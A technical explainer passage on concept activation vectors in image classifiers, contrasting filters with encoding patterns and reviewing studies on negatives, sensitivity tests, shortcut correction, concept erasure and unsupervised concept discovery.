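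They also proposed relative CAVs, whose negatives show related concepts instead of random scenes. For "striped", the negatives would be dotted and meshed textures. Such a filter measures whether a texture is more striped than dotted or meshed, and is less likely to respond to properties all three share, such as being a close-up of a surface.

In *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation* (2018), Bolei Zhou, Yiyou Sun and colleagues learned a large set of concept classifiers in advance from Broden, whose annotations mark where in an image a concept appears. Each classifier is linear and works on the embedding of a single location, so its weight vector is a filter in the sense used here. They then approximated the weight vector of each output class as a weighted sum of a few concept vectors plus a remainder. A user of this method doesn't need to collect pictures, but can only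 ask about concepts that the annotators labelled.

Recent methods mix the two approaches. *ConEx* (2026) takes positive examples from masks in which the concept is present and negative examples from the masks of other concepts. It uses the difference between their means, μ₊ − μ₋, as the concept's vector instead of training a classifier.

### How much the random examples matter

Two researchers who follow the same procedure for the same concept will get different filters if they draw different negatives. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, measured by how much. They used three textures (striped, zigzagged and dotted) and kept the positive examples fixed. For each number of negatives N from 10 to 300, they drew 50 random sets from a pool of 1,000 images, fitted a vector to each set, and added up the variances of all the weights. They repeated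 this ten times and fitted a curve of the form a/N + b to the results. For one intermediate layer of a ResNet-50, the fitted curves give these values:

| Method | Variance with 10 negatives | Variance with 300 negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| SVM (hinge loss) | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Difference of means | 0.73 | 0.03 |

Wenkmann and Garreau also prove that, under mild conditions, the variance shrinks in proportion to 1/N, and they find roughly this decline in models for images, text and tables. *α-TCAV* (2026) describes the decline as nearly universal among realistic ways of computing CAVs. However, the fitted curve for the SVM levels off at about 0.49, so adding negatives hardly helps in that case. One likely reason is that the standard software trains the SVM with a randomised optimiser, which adds variation.

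More positive examples also stabilise the vector, but they are harder to get. Wenkmann and Garreau put the average number per Broden concept at about 50. They add that a larger set can still represent the concept badly.

They recommend the difference of means for getting a stable vector, partly because it's about 46 times faster to compute than logistic regression. But the difference of means ignores Σ, so it doesn't cancel distractors, and even a very stable filter can consistently misread the concept. Pahde and colleagues compared it with an SVM on the 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an older network, and found that the SVM's readings better separated images with the concept from those without it. Wenkmann and Garreau, by contrast, found the vectors from different methods very similar. Both results are compatible with the discriminant formula, whose direction matches the difference of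 means if the variation within classes is equally large in all directions, or if the penalty outweighs that variation.

Some of the variation arises because the classification objective only loosely determines the direction. Walker (2024), in *Concept Boundary Vectors*, rotated trained vectors away from their optimum and found that the loss stayed low over a considerable range of angles in two dimensions and an even wider range in three. Filters at different angles can therefore classify nearly all the training examples identically but differ on a patch that contains something new.

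### The choice of negatives

Drawing more negative examples makes the filter more stable, but the content of those examples affects the filter's meaning, because the discriminant formula depends on the negative mean μ₋ as much as on the positive mean μ₊. In *Concept Activation Vectors*, Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) warn that a CAV can depend strongly on the rather arbitrary choice of non-concept examples, and they demonstrate an attack that exploits this.

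In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, and then fitted filters for features that dermatologists look for, using 70 images per concept and 30 random seeds. With random skin images as negatives, test accuracy was only 50 to 65%, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy rose to between 60 and 75% when the negatives were images that experts had labelled as lacking the feature.

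Accuracy improved, but filters for opposite features, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, were now often more similar to each other than to any other filter. Nicolson and colleagues suspect this is because the two concepts shared their negatives. If so, both filters may largely detect whether blood vessels are visible at all. A relative CAV, with irregular vessels as the negatives for regular ones, would target the difference between them more directly. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical filters was fit for interpreting the network. Filters for simpler features, such as dark image corners or a ruler in the picture, reached 80 to 90% accuracy.

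### Scaling, penalties and seeds

The scale of the channels affects a filter's readings only when training penalises large weights. Pahde and colleagues show that if we multiply one channel by 1,000, logistic regression without a penalty divides that channel's weight by 1,000. The filter points in a very different direction, but its readings stay the same. With a penalty, the readings change too, because a channel with small values needs a large weight, which the penalty discourages. Researchers therefore often standardise the channels before training. To use the filter on the original embeddings, they have to divide each weight by its channel's standard deviation and adjust the threshold.

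Wenkmann and Garreau varied these settings for a small network that predicts income from tabular data. Stronger penalties made the vectors more stable, and the type of scaling affected how much they varied. The seed that sets the classifier's starting weights made almost no difference. Seeds matter more when they also determine which examples the researcher draws. In a two-dimensional test by Pahde and colleagues, an SVM's direction changed from one random sample to the next when the two classes overlapped.

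A strong penalty makes the filter more stable but also makes it worse at cancelling distractors. Test accuracy on varied images is a better guide to the right penalty strength than stability alone.

### Layer and location

Filters for the same concept at two layers can measure different things. Nicolson and colleagues fitted vectors for "striped" at two successive layers late in a ResNet-50. They moved the earlier code along its vector, let the network compute the next layer, and compared the result with the later code moved along its own vector. The two results differed, though by less than with random vectors. A gap remained even when they optimised the later vector to match the earlier one. Yet the classifiers for stripes had over 96% test accuracy at every layer tested. This experiment uses filters to change the code rather than to read it, so some of the mismatch may come from the difference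 between filters and encoding directions. Still, high accuracy at two layers doesn't guarantee that the filters pick up the same aspect of stripes.

If researchers flatten the layer, as Kim and colleagues did, the filter has separate weights for every location. Nicolson and colleagues trained such filters on pictures with stripes only in certain parts of the image, and the weights were concentrated in the corresponding parts of the grid. A filter for patch embeddings uses the same weights everywhere, so it can't specialise by location.

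### Concepts that occur together

Correlated concepts cause the same problem as a distractor that correlates with the label. Nicolson and colleagues studied this problem with Elements, a dataset of artificial images of coloured and textured shapes. They trained three networks on different versions of the dataset and compared the filters for "red" and "triangle" by the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 if two filters point the same way.

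When all colours and shapes combined freely, the filters for red and triangles showed no positive association. When triangles were the only red shapes, the cosine between the filters was slightly positive. When red and triangles always came together, it approached the value for two filters of the same concept. In the version where triangles were the only red shapes, a test of the network's sensitivity suggested that the network used red to recognise striped triangles. But it had classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set correctly, so Nicolson and colleagues think it probably did not rely on colour, and attribute the result to the entangled filter.

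However, the cosine between two filters is only an indirect sign of entanglement. The exact filters (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) from the earlier example have a cosine of −0.6, although neither responds to the other's concept. Nicolson and colleagues found negative cosines between colours that exclude each other and concluded that the filter for red also means "not blue" and "not green", but exact filters could produce the same negative values. A more direct check, which matches their formal definition of entanglement, is to apply the filter for red to triangles and other shapes of the same colour and see whether the readings differ.

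If red and triangles are associated in the labelled examples, the remedy is to add examples that break the association, such as red squares to the positives and blue triangles to the negatives. Shape then varies within each class, and training the filter can cancel it like any other distractor. This works only if the network encodes the two concepts in different directions. A network whose training images never showed red without a triangle may not, in which case no choice of examples will yield separate filters.

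## Why the filter is not the direction along which the concept is written

Some of the weights in a filter trained on pictures of wheels serve only to cancel distractors, so the filter differs from the direction along which the network encodes wheels. Shifting the code along the filter, as Kim and colleagues did with concept activation vectors, treats the two as the same. Researchers who want to know how the network encodes the concept have to estimate a second vector.

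### Forward and backward models

Haufe and colleagues encountered this problem in brain imaging. An engineer building a device for a paralysed patient only needs a model that decodes the patient's intention accurately. That model can mislead a surgeon who needs to know where a brain function originates before cutting, because it may put large weights on sensors that don't pick up the function at all.

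The engineer uses a backward model, which computes latent factors from the data. In the linear case this is

Wᵀx = ŝ

The columns of W are filters, and ŝ is Haufe and colleagues' symbol for the list of their readings (not for an encoding direction). The surgeon needs a forward model, which expresses the data in terms of the factors:

x = Aŝ + ε

The columns of A are called patterns. Each entry of a pattern gives the strength and sign of its factor in one channel. The term ε is the part of the data that the factors do not explain. For simplicity, both equations assume that all averages are zero.

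Haufe and colleagues prove that a set of filters has exactly one matching set of patterns, provided that ε is uncorrelated with the readings and no reading is a combination of the others. To find the patterns, take the covariance of both sides of the forward model with the readings. The ε term drops out, which leaves

cov[x, ŝ] = A Σ_ŝ

where Σ_ŝ is the covariance of the readings. Because the readings are Wᵀx, the left-hand side also equals Σ_x W, where Σ_x is the covariance of the patch embeddings. Therefore

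A = Σ_x W Σ_ŝ⁻¹

For a single filter w, this becomes

a = Σ_x w / var[w·x] = cov[x, w·x] / var[w·x]

For each channel, the last expression gives the slope of a simple regression that predicts the channel's value from the reading. A pattern therefore predicts each channel from the concept, which is the reverse of a filter, which predicts the concept from all channels at once. The formula also implies that w·a = 1, so moving an embedding by a raises the reading by exactly 1.

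With as many filters as channels, the formula reduces to the matrix inverse described earlier. If there are fewer filters, W has no inverse, and the usual substitute, the pseudoinverse, doesn't help. For a single filter, it only rescales w and doesn't use Σ_x, which is what makes the pattern's direction differ from the filter's.

### What goes wrong when one moves along the filter

In the wheel example, the encoding direction is s = (1, 0), sunlight is a distractor along d = (1, 1), and the exact filter is w = (1, −1). Suppose that the amounts of wheel and sunlight, α and β, vary independently with variance 1. A patch embedding is (α + β, β), so its first number has variance 2, its second has variance 1, and their covariance is 1:

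Σ_x = [[2, 1], [1, 1]]

Multiplying w by this matrix gives (2 − 1, 1 − 1) = (1, 0). The reading is α, which has variance 1, so the pattern is also (1, 0). The formula recovers s exactly, although w lies 45 degrees away from s.

Suppose a class score equals the second number of the embedding. Its gradient, which lists how fast the score changes with each number, is (0, 1). The score depends on sunlight but not on wheels, since one more unit of wheel moves the embedding by (1, 0) and leaves the score unchanged. A step along the filter w moves the embedding by (1, −1), which equals 2s − d. The step therefore adds two units of wheel and removes one unit of sunlight, and the loss of sunlight lowers the score by 1. A researcher who mistook w for the encoding direction would wrongly conclude that wheels count against the class.

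The researcher can also make the opposite mistake and miss a real influence. A score with gradient (1, 1) rises by 1 with every unit of wheel but stays constant along w.

A filter's weights aren't a reliable guide to individual channels either. Haufe and colleagues construct two classes whose averages differ only in the first of two channels. The noise in the two channels is correlated, and the best linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2), so the uninformative channel gets twice the weight of the informative one. This weighting raises the correlation between the classifier's readings and the class label from 0.83 to 0.92. The pattern is proportional to (1, 0), which correctly identifies the first channel as the one that differs.

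### When the two directions coincide

A filter w and its pattern point the same way if w is an eigenvector of Σ_x, because multiplying by Σ_x then doesn't turn the filter. This is true of every filter if all channels are uncorrelated and have the same variance. It is also true of the exact filter if everything else in the embedding varies at right angles to the concept. If d were (0, 1) in the wheel example, both the filter and the pattern would be (1, 0).

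If the channels are uncorrelated but have different variances, the filter and the pattern have the same signs and zeros, but their weights are in different proportions. Haufe and colleagues note that real brain recordings hardly ever have uncorrelated channels.

Penalising the filter's weights doesn't solve the problem. A lasso penalty may leave only a few nonzero weights, but the concept can still be spread over many channels. In a simulation, Haufe and colleagues generated 100 datasets with 64 channels, in which the signal made up 10% of the data, a distractor 60% and noise 30%, and trained logistic regression on each. The filters' correlation with the true pattern was 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with a lasso penalty and 0.76 with a penalty on the filter's squared length. After conversion with the formula above, all the correlations were between 0.96 and 0.99. The filters also varied much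 more between datasets than the converted vectors did, because a filter has to adapt to the noise in each dataset.

Recordings from a person at rest gave a similar result. A single electrical source in the brain should produce a smooth, physically predictable field across the scalp. For five components of a common brain rhythm, the field of the best-fitting single source correlated with the patterns at 0.96 to 0.98, but with the filters at only 0.27 to 0.56.

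### Estimating a pattern from labels or from readings

Researchers who have labelled examples can estimate the pattern without training a filter. They replace the readings with the labels t:

a = cov[x, t] / var[t]

Pahde and colleagues call the result a pattern-based CAV. For yes-or-no labels, it is the difference of means, μ₊ − μ₋. If a share p of the examples is positive and the labels are 1 and 0, the covariance is p(1 − p)(μ₊ − μ₋) and the label variance is p(1 − p), so their ratio is μ₊ − μ₋. The difference of means is a good estimate of the encoding direction because distractors unrelated to the label average out, but it makes a poor filter when distractors are strong.

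The labels and the filter's readings give the same direction if the filter comes from linear discriminant analysis, because multiplying the filter Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋) by the covariance Σ gives μ₊ − μ₋. With a penalty, the two directions differ. In the wheel example, a very strong penalty turns the filter towards (1, 0), whose reading is α + β. The pattern computed from that reading is proportional to (2, 1), which is about 27 degrees from s, towards sunlight. Haufe and colleagues therefore advise judging a pattern together with the accuracy of the filter it came from.

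Readings have the advantage of being available for unlabelled images. Doumanoglou and colleagues rely on this to compute signal vectors only from patches where a detector finds the concept.

A pattern computed from concept labels describes how the code changes with the concept, while one computed from the filter's readings describes how the code changes with whatever the filter detects. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) makes a similar distinction in extending the method to nonlinear models. It fits a linear approximation around one input, then regresses nearby data on the approximation's output instead of the true labels, because labels would explain the task and not the model. In one test, the product of signals hidden in two input features determined the label, and a third feature contained only the noise that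 disturbed the other two. Three standard explanation methods gave the third feature substantial importance, whereas the pattern method gave it almost none.

### Tests with known concept directions

Pahde and colleagues compared filters and patterns on simulated two-dimensional embeddings before turning to images. Half of the embeddings contained a signal along (1, 0), and all contained random noise. When they scaled up the first channel, the pattern stretched along with the encoding direction, but the filter's weight shrank.

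They then added noise along a line and rotated the line by an angle τ. If σ² is the variance of the remaining noise in each channel, the filter with the least noise in its readings is proportional to

(1, −sin τ cos τ / (σ² + cos² τ))

At 45 degrees, with little other noise, this is close to the wheel filter (1, −1). The pattern stayed at (1, 0) for every angle. It also kept the correct direction with new random samples and with enough noise to make the classes overlap.

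Testing the same thing in a trained network requires knowing the encoding direction, so Pahde and colleagues inserted concepts into images themselves. They built three datasets:

- ISIC2019 contains 25,331 photographs of skin lesions. They printed a timestamp on 1% of the melanoma images.
- Pediatric Bone Age contains 12,611 X-rays of children's hands, which a network sorts into five age groups. They brightened 20% of the images in one group.
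- FunnyBirds is a generator of artificial birds. They made ten classes, each defined by a single part, such as a red wing of a certain shape, and chose the other parts at random.

Decoding Directions compares versions of the same image produced with and without the concept. The difference between their latent codes shows how the concept changes the code for that image. The paper measures alignment as the average cosine between a candidate vector and these differences. It measures separability as the AUC, the probability that a random image with the concept gets a higher reading than a random image without it.

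In the 13 VGG16 layers mentioned earlier, the SVM's filter had the higher AUC, but the pattern was better aligned on all three datasets. Standardising the channels improved the filter's alignment but did not close the gap. ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0 showed the same trend.

The alignment measure somewhat favours the pattern, because the difference of means estimates an average shift and the test compares that estimate with individual shifts of the same kind. Still, a researcher needs to know those shifts to change the amount of a concept in the code.

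### Consequences for sensitivity tests

Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors for a test called TCAV, which measures whether a class score depends on a concept. For each image with the concept, the researcher takes the inner product of the class score's gradient and the concept's vector. The TCAV score is the share of images for which this product is positive. A TCAV score near 0.5 suggests that the concept has no consistent influence on the class score.

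Pahde and colleagues first ran the test on a two-dimensional model with the gradient (1, −1) and a concept along (1, 1). These directions are perpendicular, so the concept does not affect the model's output. The sensitivity measured with the pattern was zero however they rotated the distractor, but the sensitivity measured with the filter depended on the distractor's angle.

On FunnyBirds, a network has to use the part that defines each class, because all other parts are random. The TCAV score should therefore be far from 0.5, and the largest possible distance is 0.5, at a score of 0 or 1. Patterns reached that maximum in VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, but filters from four kinds of classifier did not. In ResNet18, every method reached it. For the filter for a wing in VGG16, negative sensitivity in unrelated parts of the image outweighed positive sensitivity at the wing. The measure ignores the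 sign, however, so a vector that always pointed the wrong way would also get a perfect score.

### Consequences for model correction

If timestamps appear only on melanoma images in the training data, a network may learn to use them as a shortcut. To correct this, Pahde and colleagues continued training the network with an added penalty, the squared inner product of the score's gradient and the timestamp's vector. The penalty makes the score insensitive to movement along that vector, so it removes the shortcut only if the vector matches the encoding direction.

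They then inserted the timestamp or the extra brightness into every test image. The table shows accuracy on these altered images, with the best of the four filters in each row, and accuracy on clean images before and after correction with the pattern.

| Network and dataset | Altered images, before | Altered, best filter | Altered, pattern | Clean images, before → pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, Bone Age | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.78 → 0.78 |
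| VGG16, ISIC2019 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.82 → 0.80 |
| ResNet18, Bone Age | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.76 → 0.75 |
| ResNet18, ISIC2019 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.84 → 0.76 |
| EfficientNet-B0, Bone Age | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.79 → 0.74 |
| EfficientNet-B0, ISIC2019 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.87 → 0.86 |

The pattern did best in five of the six cases, and by a wide margin for timestamps in VGG16. It cut the share of the prediction that an attribution method traced to the timestamp from 0.62 to 0.26, while no filter brought it below 0.54. But the correction sometimes reduced accuracy on clean images, most of all in ResNet18 on ISIC2019. Pahde and colleagues suggest that the pattern did worse for ResNet18 on Bone Age because other useful signals were correlated with brightness.

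The advantage was much smaller for artefacts that occur naturally in ISIC2019. For band-aids, correcting VGG16 with the pattern raised accuracy on altered images from 0.75 to 0.79, compared with 0.78 for the best filters. The same correction made no difference in ResNet18 and lowered accuracy from 0.82 to 0.79 in EfficientNet-B0. These two newer networks had relied little on band-aids before the correction.

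### Removing a concept from the code

Researchers can also try to delete a concept from the code instead of retraining the network. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) work out which direction the deletion must use. They model an activation as the sum of an intended concept, an unwanted concept and noise, where each concept has its own direction. If the unwanted concept varies independently of the rest, its pattern is its encoding direction v, and its filter is proportional to Σ⁻¹v.

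A simple deletion measures some amount g·x and subtracts that amount times a direction a, where g·a = 1. Afterwards, the covariance between the code and the concept is

cov[x, α] − a (g·cov[x, α])

This is zero only if a points along cov[x, α], which is the pattern. Otherwise, another linear filter can still pick up the concept.

In the wheel example, with the embedding (α + β, β), there are three natural ways to attempt the deletion:

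- Removing the component along the filter (1, −1) leaves (α/2 + β, α/2 + β). The original filter now always returns zero, but both numbers still contain half of the wheel.
- Removing the component along the pattern (1, 0) leaves (0, β). The wheel is gone, but so is the sunlight in the first number.
- Measuring the wheel with the filter and subtracting that amount of the pattern leaves (β, β), which is the original embedding without the wheel.

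The last option corresponds to LEACE, an erasure method that Fel and colleagues describe as combining both directions. It subtracts along the pattern, by an amount that the filter determines.

### Between the filter and the pattern

Fel and colleagues also place the two vectors on a single scale. For a direction u of length 1, let R² be the squared correlation between the concept and the readings along u, and let V be the variance of those readings. They look for the direction that maximises

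R² × V^γ

When γ = 0, only prediction matters, which gives the least-squares filter. Setting γ = 1 gives the difference of means. As γ grows further, the direction approaches the first principal component, along which the code varies most, whether or not that variation is related to the concept.

The wheel example shows why γ = 1 selects the pattern. The filter predicts the wheel perfectly, so R² is 1, but the embedding varies little along the filter, so V is only 0.5 and the product is 0.5. Along the pattern, sunlight lowers R² to 0.5, but V is 2, so the product is 1.

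To compare directions along this scale, Fel and colleagues used Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which a classifier can mistake a water or land background for evidence about the bird. They trained classifiers on fixed image codes, penalized reliance on the background direction, and measured accuracy on the worst-performing group of images. The least-squares filter gave only about 61% with a linear classifier and 63% with a nonlinear one. Accuracy rose quickly as γ increased, levelled off between 1 and 2, and then declined. Near γ = 1.5, the nonlinear classifier was about 1.5 percentage points more accurate than it was with the difference of means.

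Fel and colleagues suggest that penalising the filter mostly constrains directions with little variation, so the classifier can still use the background through other directions. The experiment supports penalising a direction other than the filter, but it doesn't show that the exact pattern is the best choice, since a range of directions worked about equally well.

Measurements in language models indicate how large the angle can be in trained networks. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, trained linear classifiers on the internal states of two models as they reasoned through problems. The classifiers predicted whether a state, transferred into a run without written reasoning, would lead to the correct answer. Across 25 tasks and three layers, the median cosine between a classifier's weights and its pattern was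 0.30 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B, which correspond to angles of about 73 and 77 degrees. The median cosine between the pattern and the difference of means was 0.99. These figures come from text models and an unusual concept, so the angles in vision models may differ.

Mehrafarin and Konstas also trained each classifier five times on different parts of the data. Between the two least similar versions of each classifier, the median cosine similarity for the weights was 0.82 in one model and 0.84 in the other, but for the patterns it was 0.99.

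### Where the filter is the better choice

The pattern still isn't a better detector than the filter, because it doesn't cancel distractors. Pahde and colleagues recommend filters for deciding whether a concept is present, and for concept bottleneck models, which classify images from a list of concept readings. A researcher with a good pattern can turn it into a filter by computing Σ_x⁻¹a, which Haufe and colleagues suggest for new recordings that contain the same signal but different noise.

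Patterns also have a weakness that filters largely avoid. If the concept is correlated with something else in the examples, the pattern includes part of the direction that encodes the other thing. In the earlier case where wheel pictures are sunnier on average but sunlight also varies within both groups, the trained filter cancels most of the sunlight. But the averages differ by (4, 1), so the pattern is tilted 14 degrees towards sunlight. A class score that depends only on sunlight would then seem to respond to wheels, even though the researcher used the pattern.

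A better filter wouldn't fix this. Wheels and sunlight occur together in these examples, so even the readings of the exact filter (1, −1) are correlated with sunlight. Haufe and colleagues point out that data analysis can't distinguish a natural association from one that the experiment's design created. They still prefer patterns for interpretation, because a pattern highlights only channels statistically related to the concept, while a filter can also give large weights to channels that aren't.

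The bias disappears if the examples are balanced so that sunlight is equally common with and without wheels. Training a filter doesn't require this balance. If balancing isn't possible, the full formula can separate correlated concepts, because Σ_ŝ⁻¹ accounts for the correlations between readings. With the exact filters (1, −1) for wheel and (0, 1) for sunlight, it returns the correct encoding directions, (1, 0) and (1, 1), as long as the two concepts aren't perfectly correlated. But this requires an accurate filter for every correlated concept, including those nobody has thought to label.

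## Learning filters without labels

Researchers who train filters on labelled examples can only find concepts that somebody has already marked in images. They can avoid this limit by searching unlabelled patch embeddings for directions that would make good concept detectors, and naming the concepts afterwards. Doumanoglou and colleagues developed one such method over three papers. Their experiments mostly use the photographs in Broden, but the learning algorithm never uses the annotations.

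### Clusters with flat boundaries

A concept detector divides the latent space in two. The boundary is the set of points where w·x = b, which is a hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three). The filter w is perpendicular to the boundary and points towards the positive side, where the detector accepts patches. In directional clustering, the positive side of each boundary is a cluster. These clusters can overlap, and a patch can lie outside all of them, whereas k-means, a common clustering method, assigns each point only to the cluster with the nearest centre.

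Any set of filters and thresholds produces clusters, so the method needs a way to tell good clusters from bad. In 2023, Doumanoglou and colleagues started from the observation that a patch usually shows only a few of the many things a photograph can contain. If the detectors correspond to concepts, each patch should belong to only a few clusters. When the concepts are mutually exclusive, such as car, plane and sky, it should belong to at most one.

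For example, suppose that most patch embeddings lie along the diagonals (1, 1) and (−1, 1), and that every detector has a threshold of 2. If the filters are the two axes, the patch (4, 4) gets the readings 4 and 4, so it belongs to both clusters. If the filters lie along the diagonals, at (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), the readings are about 5.7 and 0, so the patch belongs to only one. Searching for sparse memberships therefore turns the filters from the axes towards the diagonals.

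Nothing in the criterion refers to what people recognise, so researchers still have to check whether each cluster matches a concept.

### From perpendicular filters to pairs of directions

The 2023 method, Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction, requires filters to have length 1 and to be perpendicular to one another. When there are as many filters as channels, learning them amounts to rotating the axes of the latent space. The method also standardises each filter's readings to mean 0 and variance 1 and applies one shared threshold. Every filter's threshold is therefore the same number of standard deviations above its mean reading, however common the concept is.

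Doumanoglou and colleagues justified the right angles with the example of two independent concepts, "car" and "red". If their filters were less than 90 degrees apart, the detectors would classify some patches as red just because they showed a car. Angles above 90 degrees would make sense for mutually exclusive concepts, but many directions can't all be much more than 90 degrees apart. When the researchers spread more than 64 vectors as widely as they could, the vectors were nearly perpendicular. They acknowledged that the argument doesn't cover positively correlated concepts, such as "car" and "car wheel".

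Another problem is that the 2023 method can only find perpendicular filters. To read a concept exactly, a filter must be perpendicular to the other concepts' encoding directions, but it need not be perpendicular to their filters. If a full set of perpendicular filters of length 1 reads every concept exactly, the encoding directions must equal the filters, so they must be perpendicular too. The exact filters in the earlier two-concept example are 127 degrees apart, so the 2023 method could not have found them.

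That method also does not account for how the network uses the patch embeddings. *Concept Basis Extraction for Latent Space Interpretation of Image Classifiers* (Doumanoglou, Zarpalas and Driessens, 2024) added a connection to the network's predictions. Its example is a photograph of a park with a person, a tree and a bench. If these concepts are the reason for the label "park", removing them from the latent code should leave the network unable to choose a class.

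The new loss (a quantity to be reduced in training) applies this idea to every image. Where a reading exceeds its threshold, the algorithm moves the patch embedding back along the filter to the boundary, then passes the altered embedding through the rest of the network. The loss is lowest when the network assigns every class the same probability. However, moving along the filter removes the concept and nothing else only if the filter and the encoding direction coincide.

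The 2026 method, Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs, drops the right-angle requirement and the standardisation, and learns a separate encoding direction for each filter. The table lists the main changes.

| | 2023 method | 2024 method | 2026 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angles between filters | 90° | 90° | Any |
| Thresholds | Shared, after standardising | Shared, after standardising | One per filter |
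| Use of the network's later layers | None | Removes detected concepts | Makes all concepts ambiguous |
| Encoding directions | None | None | One per filter |

### Memberships and sparsity

The 2026 algorithm begins with random or unfinished filters and improves them in small steps, as in ordinary neural network training. At each step it takes a batch of patch embeddings and computes all I readings for each patch. Each detector's sigmoid output serves as the patch's membership in that cluster:

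yᵢ = σ(wᵢ·x − bᵢ)

To measure how evenly a patch's membership is spread over the clusters, the algorithm divides each yᵢ by the sum of all the patch's memberships. This gives shares qᵢ that add up to 1. The sparsity loss is the entropy of these shares:

−(q₁ log₂ q₁ + … + q_I log₂ q_I)

It is 0 if one cluster has the whole share, 1 if two clusters have half each, and 2 if four clusters have a quarter each.

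Because the shares always add up to 1, the entropy doesn't reveal whether any detector actually accepts the patch. The maximum activation loss addresses this by using the memberships themselves inside the logarithm:

−(q₁ log₂ y₁ + … + q_I log₂ y_I)

This equals the sparsity loss minus the base-2 logarithm of the patch's total membership. The table shows both losses for a patch and four detectors.

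| Memberships | Sparsity loss | Maximum activation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.90, 0.90, 0.10, 0.10 | 1.47 | 0.47 |
| 0.097, 0.001, 0.001, 0.001 | 0.24 | 3.56 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 2.00 | 0.01 |

Only the first row keeps both losses low. In the third row, the sparsity loss is just as low, even though no detector accepts the patch. In the last row, the maximum activation loss is almost zero because every detector accepts it.

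The 2023 method averaged the sparsity loss over all patches equally. The 2026 version, called focal sparsity loss, gives more weight to patches whose membership is still spread over several clusters, so training concentrates on them. A patch that belongs equally to k clusters gets a weight of about 1 − (1/k)^μ, where μ is a setting. With μ = 1, the weight is 0 for one cluster, 0.5 for two and 0.75 for four.

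### Cluster sizes and margins

Putting every patch in the same cluster would satisfy both of these losses, so two further losses limit cluster size. The inactive classifier loss penalises clusters below a minimum size, and the excessively active classifier loss penalises clusters above a maximum. For ResNet18, Doumanoglou and colleagues set these limits at 400 and 50,000 patches.

The algorithm measures a cluster's size by raising each membership to a power greater than 1 and then averaging the results. With a power of 2, a membership of 0.95 counts as about 0.90, but one of 0.5 counts as only 0.25. A detector therefore can't reach the minimum size just by giving many patches memberships near 0.5.

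The maximum margin loss is the average length of the filters. As in a support vector machine, a shorter filter means a wider margin. A patch embedding reaches a membership of 0.73 at a distance of 1/‖w‖ beyond the boundary, where ‖w‖ is the filter's length, so the distance is 0.2 for a filter of length 5. Short filters therefore give high memberships only to patches well inside the cluster, which encourages boundaries that pass through sparsely populated regions.

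### Signal vectors

To estimate encoding directions, the algorithm applies the covariance formula for patterns to each filter's readings, but only on patches in that filter's own cluster:

ŝᵢ = cov[x, wᵢ·x] / var[wᵢ·x], over patches with wᵢ·x > bᵢ

The signal vector is estimated only from patches that show the concept, because many concepts exclude one another. In photographs, patches with a lot of car contain little tree, so an estimate of the car's signal vector from all patches would include some of the tree's direction with a negative sign. Among patches that show a car, the amount of tree is always low and may no longer depend on the amount of car.

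The size of this bias can be calculated for the artificial data that Doumanoglou and colleagues used. Each patch belongs to one of three equally common concepts. The latent factor of that concept lies between 2.75 and 5, and the other two lie between 0 and 2.25. Given the true latent factors of all patches, the formula returns

s₁ − 0.4s₂ − 0.4s₃

for the first concept, which is about 38 degrees from s₁. Restricted to patches that contain the concept, the formula returns s₁. In the experiment, too, the restricted estimates aligned perfectly with the true directions, while the unrestricted ones were less reliable.

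A signal vector depends on its filter's readings, so if the filter for "car" also responds to trees, the car signal vector will include some of the tree direction. The filter-signal orthogonality loss therefore penalises the root mean square of the cosines between each filter and every other concept's signal vector. Changing a filter during training also changes its signal vector, so the algorithm has to adjust both together.

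This loss covers one of the conditions for exact readings, and the covariance formula satisfies another, because it always gives wᵢ·ŝᵢ = 1. The filters should also be perpendicular to the distractors, but the algorithm never estimates the distractors' directions. Doumanoglou and colleagues rely on the other losses to make the filters perpendicular to them.

### Uncertainty Region Alignment

The 2026 method also uses the network's later layers, through a loss called Uncertainty Region Alignment. It rests on the hypothesis that a network's prediction is uncertain when the concept information in the latent code is ambiguous. A patch is most ambiguous when it lies on the boundaries of all detectors at once. The algorithm therefore looks for a shift δ such that

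Wᵀ(x − δ) = b

where the columns of W are the filters and b is the list of their thresholds. If there are fewer filters than channels, many shifts satisfy this equation, and the method has two ways to choose among them.

The unconstrained version takes the shortest shift:

δ = (Wᵀ)⁺(Wᵀx − b)

The symbol ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, which gives the shortest solution when there are many. The constrained version allows only combinations of signal vectors. Writing the shift as δ = Ŝv, where the columns of Ŝ are the signal vectors, and solving for v gives

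δ = Ŝ(WᵀŜ)⁺(Wᵀx − b)

If every filter is exactly perpendicular to the other concepts' signal vectors, WᵀŜ is the identity matrix. The constrained shift then subtracts each concept's signal vector, scaled by how far that concept's reading exceeds its threshold.

The unconstrained and constrained shifts give different results in the wheel example, where the filter is (1, −1) and the encoding direction is (1, 0). The patch (5, 2) contains 3 units of wheel and 2 of sunlight. Its reading is 3, which is 2 above the threshold of 1. The unconstrained shift moves the patch to (4, 3), which reduces wheel to 1 unit but increases sunlight to 3. The constrained shift moves it to (3, 2), which also reduces wheel to 1 unit but leaves sunlight at 2.

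After shifting all patches of an image, the algorithm applies the layer's ReLU and runs the rest of the network. The loss is the negative entropy of the predicted class probabilities, so training favours filters and signal vectors whose shifts spread probability more evenly across the classes.

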